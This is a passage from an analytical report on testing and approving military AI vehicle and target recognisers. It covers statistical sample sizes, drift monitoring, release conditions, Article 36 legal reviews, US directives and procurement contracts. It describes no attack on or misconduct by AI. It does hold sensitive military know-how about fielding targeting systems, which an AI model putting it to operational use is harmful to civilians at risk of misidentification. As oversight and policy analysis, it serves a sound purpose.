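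Small trials are a weak check on calibration. AdaptSAPS measures calibration by sorting answers into five equal groups by stated probability and comparing each group's average probability with its actual share of targets. A mission of 120 images leaves 24 per group. Where the true probability is 50%, even a perfectly calibrated system would typically show a gap of about ten percentage points by chance. Wise and colleagues therefore advise comparing scores only between samples of similar size.

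### How many trials are enough

The formula that gave 59 vehicles for a 5% error rate has a simple approximation. After $n$ independent trials without an error, the highest error rate still compatible with the results at 95% confidence is

$$e \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes 300 trials without an error, the results support a claim that its error rate is at most 1%. If only 30 of those trials took place in snow, the bound for snow is 10%. One error in 300 trials raises the overall bound to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

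Testing claims about false alarms often requires the largest samples. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is military, a recogniser that detects 95% of military vehicles needs a false alarm rate below about 0.11% to reach 90% precision. To confirm that rate, the buyer would have to test it on about 2,800 different civilian vehicles without a false alarm. A test set that contains mainly military vehicles can't support the claim.

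Testing many conditions also requires more vehicles per condition. The coverage table has 18 cells, and each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If the cells are independent, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 60%. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5% in all 18 cells, the testers would need 115 error-free vehicles per cell, almost twice the 59 they need for one cell alone.

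These counts assume independent trials, but frames of the same vehicle are not independent. If a recogniser is right on all 3,000 frames of ten tanks, treating every frame as a trial gives an upper bound of 0.1% on its error rate. But if it tends to get either all or none of a tank's frames right, there are effectively only ten trials, and the bound is 26%. Altered copies of an image add even less evidence than separate frames. Bapst and colleagues turned 221 photographs of C-130 transport aircraft into 10,000 test images by shifting, rotating and resizing them. If a recogniser made no errors on these images, counting each one as a trial would give a bound of 0.03%, but counting only the 221 originals would give 1.4%, and the bound would be higher still if some of them show the same aircraft.

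### Conditions of release

Test results are useful to a commander only if they are written as conditions the unit can follow. The table gives an invented example for the drone recogniser.

| Part of the release | Example |
|---|---|
| Approved use | Daylight, oblique views, dry ground or mud, visibility above 2 km |
| Triggers for retesting | New region, new camera, changed model, first snowfall |
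| Signals to watch | Share of "unknown" answers, share of vehicles reported as military, errors in a weekly random check |
| Response | Remove labels from the screen and identify vehicles by eye until a retest |

Each entry in the approval should be based on a measurement. The approval leaves out snow because 30 trials were too few to show that the system met the required error rate, and the visibility limit comes from the haze test. Someone must also have the authority to refuse release when the results do not meet the requirements.

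The Center for a New American Security's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises 22 practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed on after nearly two years of unofficial talks. The full text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, validation and verification), calls for testing before and after deployment, and again before every redeployment to a different operational environment. It also recommends that plans set out when and how to update a model in the field, what tactical units must do, and how to respond to unanticipated errors or a system that stops meeting its performance goals.

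The practices specifically address systems that keep learning during use, because these can change into versions that nobody has tested. The triggers in the table would not cover such changes unless every automatic update counted as a changed model.

American and Chinese experts agreed on these practices, but they were academics and former officials, and the practices bind no government. The practices also set no thresholds for what counts as a different operational environment. A move from Ukraine to the Philippines obviously qualifies, but it is unclear whether the first snowfall does, so each release document has to define such changes in measurable terms. The US defence department also favours repeated testing. Its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists unknown performance in untested scenarios as a challenge and recommends iterative tests and continued validation.

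Monitoring a system's inputs can reveal changes immediately, but those changes are often harmless, and a daily two-sample test at the 5% level would raise about 18 false alarms a year even with no shift. Detectors that track the error rate react only when performance suffers, but they need correct labels soon after each prediction, as Bayram and colleagues point out. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that raises an alarm when error rises too far above its pre-release level, while limiting the chance of a false alarm. In military use, a strike may destroy the evidence of what a vehicle was, so analysts should check a random sample of the vehicles the system has classified, including those that were not attacked.

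A check on a small random sample detects only large losses in accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) counts a fall in accuracy as harmful only if it is too large to be sampling noise. With 1,280 examples from each period, the fall must exceed 4.8 percentage points. With 100 examples, the same formula gives a threshold of 17 points. The formula is deliberately cautious, and a test designed for high accuracies would detect smaller losses, but no method can reliably detect a two-point loss from a sample of 100 vehicles.

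### Failures that nobody can foresee one by one

Holland Michel argued in *Known Unknowns* that data problems make autonomous systems liable to failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate", which would limit what testing can achieve. Inevitability and unpredictability are separate claims, and the evidence for them differs.

Any recogniser in daily use will eventually fail, because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of identifications. A system with an error rate of 0.1% has a 1% chance of making at least one error in ten identifications and a 99.3% chance in 5,000.

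Testers can estimate a system's overall error rate even though many individual failures are impossible to anticipate. Suppose there are 1,000 odd conditions that each cause an error and each occur once in 100,000 identifications. A test on 300 randomly chosen vehicles in the field has only a 0.3% chance of including any particular condition. Together, though, the conditions affect 1% of identifications, so the test should include about three of these errors. The US Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) notes in a report on software safety that no practical dataset can cover every possible event. A random sample can be used to estimate the overall rate without covering every event, provided that it comes from the conditions of use. The estimate no longer holds if the unit moves to another country.

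Some failures are described as unforeseeable when nobody tested for them. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* recounts a 2020 demonstration of software that could supposedly tell military from civilian vehicles. In the video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Anyone who watched closely could have found that fault. The article's other examples, such as an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of radiators for people, are harder to anticipate.

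An average error rate can also mislead because a model's mistakes are usually not random, as the textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* explains. A recogniser with a 1% error rate may make no errors for weeks and then fail on half the vehicles it sees one foggy morning. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, expects AI in weapons to have the same latent failure modes as self-driving cars, meaning faults that stay hidden until particular conditions expose them.

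Testers should therefore use planned tests for the conditions they know about and a trial run for the others. In the trial, the unit can run the system for some weeks in the intended area without acting on its output, while analysts label a random sample. The sample should cover many days and places, since 300 vehicles from one clear afternoon would reveal little about how the system performs in fog.

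This would also make it easier to assign responsibility for failures. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) write in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that it may be impossible to hold people responsible for a failure that nobody could specifically have anticipated, even though knowing that all such systems fail may itself be a reason to expect harm. A commander who has a measured error rate knows roughly how many failures to expect, even without knowing what the next one will be.

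Limits on use reduce harm whatever the cause of the error. If a system has an unforeseen error rate of 0.1%, 5,000 identifications produce about five errors. If the system is approved for only 500 of those cases, the expected number of errors falls to about 0.5, and an analyst with an independent source who catches 80% of errors would reduce it to about 0.1. The 80% is an assumption that needs testing with the analyst under realistic time pressure. The calculation also assumes that the 500 cases are no harder than the rest.

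A limit on a system's use fails if the system cannot detect when it has crossed that limit. One proposal would allow autonomous weapons to attack only other machines, such as uncrewed drones. Holland Michel told Popular Science that if such a weapon attacks people because its data about a building are incomplete, "you're back to square one". Limits that do not depend on recognition are safer. A fixed geographic boundary, a maximum flight time or a ban on use in towns still applies when the system misidentifies a target, although someone must have checked that the area inside the boundary contains no civilians.

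## Legal reviews, procurement and international rules

Testers can recommend limits on a system, but someone else needs the power to impose them. An independent test office may only be able to report that the evidence is weak. A legal reviewer can conclude that a weapon would be unlawful in certain conditions, a buyer can refuse to accept it, and a senior official can withhold approval. Developers are likely to do the data work that these people demand, and may skip the rest.

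### What a weapons review can ask about data

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article does not specify who should carry out the review or what evidence they should consider, and it does not give the reviewer a veto. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its defence department reviews weapons under its own rules.

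The words "in some or all circumstances" are important for identification systems because a system's precision can depend heavily on where it is used. The vehicle recogniser's precision was 95% where half the vehicles were military, but 16% where one in a hundred was. If a weapon attacked everything the recogniser reported as military, about one attack in 20 would hit a civilian vehicle in the first setting, and about five in six would in the second. The law sets no maximum error rate, but a reviewer could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the two settings.

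A single accuracy figure would not allow this distinction. The reviewer would need at least the following evidence.

| What the reviewer needs to know | Evidence about the data |
|---|---|
| Where and when forces may use the weapon | The written operating domain |
| Whether the tests covered those conditions | Error rates and numbers of separate vehicles for each cell of the coverage table |
| How many civilian vehicles it might attack | The false alarm rate and the expected share of military vehicles |
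| Whether leakage raised the test score | A record of which flights and vehicles went into training and testing |
| Whether the tested model is the one in use | The model's version and the datasets behind it |

Few lawyers could judge all of this alone, so a data specialist should take part in the review. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI report (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), recommends reviewing a system as early as possible in its design. If a reviewer asks in the first month whether the data covers snow, winter data collection can still be added to the plan, whereas just before release the reviewer can only limit the conditions in which the system is approved for use.

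### Decision support and retrained models

Article 36 does not define "new", "weapon", "means" or "method". A drone that attacks vehicles is clearly a weapon, but software that ranks targets for an officer may not be, even if its mistakes lead to the same strike. A government could review such software as part of a method of warfare, or read the terms more narrowly and skip the review. It would be safer to review any system whose errors could plausibly cause an attack on the wrong target.

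Military AI may also move beyond giving advice. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes the American targeting doctrine revised in April 2026. The doctrine envisions systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

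It is also unclear when a retrained model counts as new and needs another review. If a review takes three months and the supplier updates the model every two weeks, the reviewers will finish about six versions behind. They can't realistically start again after each update, but ignoring the updates would be unsafe, because retrained models with equal test scores can behave differently on a new sensor.

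The review could approve a set of limits and a retest for every update, with a full review only if the sensor, region or list of classes changes. Even the retest would need many vehicles. Showing an error rate of at most 5% in all 18 cells of the coverage table requires testing 115 vehicles per cell without an error, or 2,070 in total. With 26 updates a year and new vehicles for each, the buyer would need 53,820 a year. Reusing the same images would reduce that number but gradually weaken the test. Most armed forces would probably have to accept fewer updates, with an exception for urgent repairs.

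### Directive 3000.09 and its pending update

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires developers to verify a weapon's hardware and software and to test the whole system realistically. Developmental tests check whether the system meets its specification, and operational tests check whether it works for its intended users in realistic conditions. The directive also calls for further testing when a system changes after its first operational tests.

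US Defense Department policy requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless the weapon is exempt. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the 2012 version neither banned such weapons nor required a "human in the loop". Human Rights Watch (2023) says the current version does not cover the CIA, which has been active in the use of armed drones. The group also wants the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers.

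The scrutiny a weapon gets depends on how the Pentagon classifies it. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous one can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives an example of how hard the two can be to tell apart. A brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may search for them one by one.

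The swarm's recogniser probably could not determine whether a tank belonged to the original formation that the operator selected. It was trained on images labelled "tank", so it can recognise only that class of object, and nothing in a new image shows whether the tank belonged to that formation.

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. There seems to have been no public report of a new version by early December.

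The memorandum also requires AI for national security to be reliable and robust. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". No test could show that a recogniser meets this definition literally, because the conditions outside its operating domain are unlimited. A more practical reading is that the system should fail safely in those conditions, for instance by withholding its labels. The memorandum gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods and calls for an AI test range if money is available.

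Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could prevent a supplier from quietly substituting a retrained model for one that had passed its tests.

In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring reads the memorandum as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. But the memorandum itself refers to companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A supplier that had no night images might still hesitate to insist on "not for use at night". Buyers can reduce this risk by requiring suppliers to report the limits of their tests as technical information, separately from any terms about permitted use.

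### Who tests American systems

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational testing independently of the programmes that build the weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46, as Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports. He argued that it did redundant work that slowed weapons delivery. A follow-up letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cites news reports that the Pentagon was cutting DOT&E's budget by 80% and that DOT&E had dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

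In *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (Air & Space Forces Magazine), former officials said that cuts to the US Defense Department's test enterprise could speed up fielding at the risk of losing independent oversight. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes.

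GAO also asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programmes and those on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. Without such a rule, an overloaded office may give these programmes less attention. But outside testing is most useful for recognisers developed quickly or in secret, because few other people will see their data.

A second GAO report, published in October 2026, examined ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story, officials on four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible AI tenets. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

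Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for all 300, and some were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because developers have to plan for it. If nobody arranges to save field images and label a sample of them, there will be nothing to measure later. The tenets come from a memo and are not binding instructions. The division that promotes them had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations on staffing and oversight but had not carried them out by 22 October.

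Project Agincourt, which Hegseth launched on 30 September 2026, moves part of the testing to new organisations. A portfolio manager for unmanned systems will handle development tests, and a joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The task force will probably know the conditions of use well, but it also has a reason to pass systems it has to deploy, so someone outside it should hold the test data.

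Hegseth also signed a memo on 28 September to speed up approvals of counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, and officials can grant interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. The department's release, published by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that officials who refuse a request must document their reasons, but does not mention a similar duty for those who approve one. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

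Much of this is sensible, because filling in the same form twice does not make a system safer. The risk lies in how officials apply the rule that services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If a recogniser that separates drones from birds moves from a desert base to a coastal one, the software stays the same but the birds and background change. The recogniser might not be retested unless officials count the move as a material change.

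### Britain and Ukraine

Under a 2024 directive, each command and component organisation of Britain's defence ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, so more people now have specific responsibility for such questions. In November 2025 the ministry began a trial of the AI Model Arena, built with the British company Advai to test models against the ministry's benchmarks. The value of those benchmarks for a recogniser will depend on whether their images resemble those from the place where it will be used.

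British procurement rules from 2024 limit digital programmes to three years. The ministry plans to field a minimum capability quickly and then improve it. This suits data work well if the first version covers a narrow operating domain, such as oblique views over dry ground, and later data collection widens it, but it would be dangerous if the first version covered the full domain with fewer tests. Goussac and Boulanin note that the procurement model contains no explicit guidance on how the ministry's commitments on responsible AI should affect purchases.

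Ukraine relies more on its front-line units, which can buy directly from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products. Brave1, a state-led defence technology programme, runs the catalogue. Products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review first, but few details are public. In 2024 Ukraine's digital ministry said it did not intend to propose any regulation of defence AI.

A unit that buys its own recogniser knows the local terrain and can complain quickly when the system misses tanks. The unit is less likely to notice false alarms on civilian vehicles, so its complaints can't replace a test on labelled civilian traffic.

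### What a contract can require

A buyer has the most influence over a supplier before signing the contract. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that governments publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test procedures. They also want contracts to require the documents that legal reviewers need and to provide for repeated assessment as a system changes. A 2022 American plan called for standard contract language on independent testing, remedies and performance monitoring.

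For the drone recogniser, the terms might look like this invented example.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Data access | The buyer's reviewers may inspect training images, labels and provenance records, at the supplier's offices if necessary |
| Documentation | The supplier delivers the coverage table and the error rate for each cell before acceptance |
| Retesting | Each new model version must pass the buyer's sealed test before installation |
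| Field data | The buyer returns a labelled sample of images, and the supplier reports faults found by other customers |
| Liability | The supplier repairs failures inside the operating domain at its own cost, while the buyer answers for use outside it |

These terms matter because the supplier knows far more than the buyer, including which images it could not get. The buyer may see only a successful demonstration. A SIPRI essay points to a shortage of military staff who understand AI and the variety of suppliers, some of them start-ups new to defence. Companies may also treat their data and methods as trade secrets.

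A supplier may have little financial reason to fill a gap that nobody will find. Let $K$ be the cost of collecting the missing images, $q$ the chance that the buyer discovers the gap, and $L$ what the supplier would lose if it did. A supplier that cares only about money will collect the images if

$$qL > K$$

Suppose collecting the images would cost the supplier \$2 million and discovery that they are missing would cost it \$5 million. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected loss is \$0.5 million, so the supplier does not collect them. A sealed test that includes snow might raise the chance to 90% and the expected loss to \$4.5 million, which would make collecting the images worthwhile. Raising the penalty to \$25 million would also work in theory, but it might bankrupt a start-up or deter it from bidding.

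Independent testing is therefore more useful than a supplier's promise of accuracy. Goussac and Boulanin say states need their own experts or trusted outside evaluators to check suppliers' claims. They also warn that close cooperation could let industry shape military requirements. For example, a company with a large archive of daytime footage has a reason to suggest a daytime test.

Liability terms can determine which party pays for a repair, but they can't transfer a state's legal responsibility for an attack. They also need to cover data that the supplier did not provide. After the Minab strike, Palantir said it was not responsible for the intelligence in Maven or for finding faults in it, while some of Maven's users had expected the software to flag stale information. A contract should name who must check the age of each record.

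GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that US agencies collect and apply lessons from past AI purchases. Buyers of recognition systems would benefit most from a shared list of the conditions in which earlier systems failed.

### International principles and the Geneva talks

Governments have agreed on many principles for military AI but few details about data. Goussac and Boulanin compare nine sets of principles from 2019 to 2025, including those of NATO, the United States, Britain and Japan. Nearly all call for measures against bias but do not specify which kinds. They also consistently call for rigorous testing throughout a system's life. More concrete about data is the American-led Political Declaration of 2023, under which states should let their own defence personnel audit the data sources of military AI.

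The set adopted in 2024 came from a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). A global commission linked to the summits published a report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. Goussac and Boulanin cite it as one sign of a growing consensus that states should put their principles into practice. Putting them into practice would require much more specific rules.

The Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties agreed in 2013 to discuss the subject. In 2023 the UN's *New Agenda for Peace* called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but Just Security reports that disagreement over definitions helped prevent one. In November 2026 the states in Geneva agreed to start developing rules, without deciding whether these would be legally binding.

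Participants in the talks have repeatedly named legal reviews as a safeguard. The new rules could strengthen this safeguard by listing the evidence about data that a review must consider. SIPRI and Canada's defence department laid some groundwork for this when they presented the procurement report at a side event in Geneva in March 2026.

### Binding rules or national practice

National policy can change quickly, which is the strongest argument for binding rules. Between May 2025 and June 2026, one American administration halved the staff of its main independent test office and ordered a new version of its autonomous weapons policy within 90 days. Human Rights Watch wants both national law and an international treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. A treaty could also make careful testing less of a disadvantage, because rivals that complied would have to spend time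 on it too.

Compliance with a treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but to check a recogniser's training data they would need access to secret images. A treaty with detailed technical standards could also go out of date before enough states ratified it. National rules are easier to revise, and the officials who write them can see the data.

Opponents of binding rules also argue that slow testing leads to deaths and a loss of military advantage. In January 2026 Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Ukraine's experience gives this argument some support, because an enemy can develop countermeasures to a new system within months.

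Whether testing is worth the delay depends on how likely a hidden fault is. Suppose a working counter-drone system would save four lives a month and testing takes one month. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance the system has a fault that would kill 30 people before anyone withdrew it, and that testing would find such a fault 80% of the time. Waiting would lose $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$ lives on average and save $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 30 = 2.4$, so fielding the system at once is better. If the chance of a fault is 30%, waiting would lose 2.8 lives and save 7.2, so testing first is better.

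The figures are invented, and the calculation counts all lives equally, although the people protected may be soldiers and the people hit by mistake may be civilians. It still shows why good data records can save time. If the coverage table shows that the new base resembles places already tested, a commander has grounds for a quick approval. Without the table, nobody knows whether the chance of a fault is closer to 10% or 30%.

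The most promising binding rule would therefore be short. It could require each state to define the conditions in which a system may be used, test it on data from those conditions, and retest it when the conditions or the model change. National authorities would set the sample sizes and error limits. Such a rule would be hard to enforce from outside, but it would give a state's own lawyers and testers a legal reason to refuse a release.

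Rules that cover only autonomous weapons would leave out many systems that identify targets. In Minab, people approved a target from an outdated record, so a treaty on weapons that select their own targets would probably not have applied.
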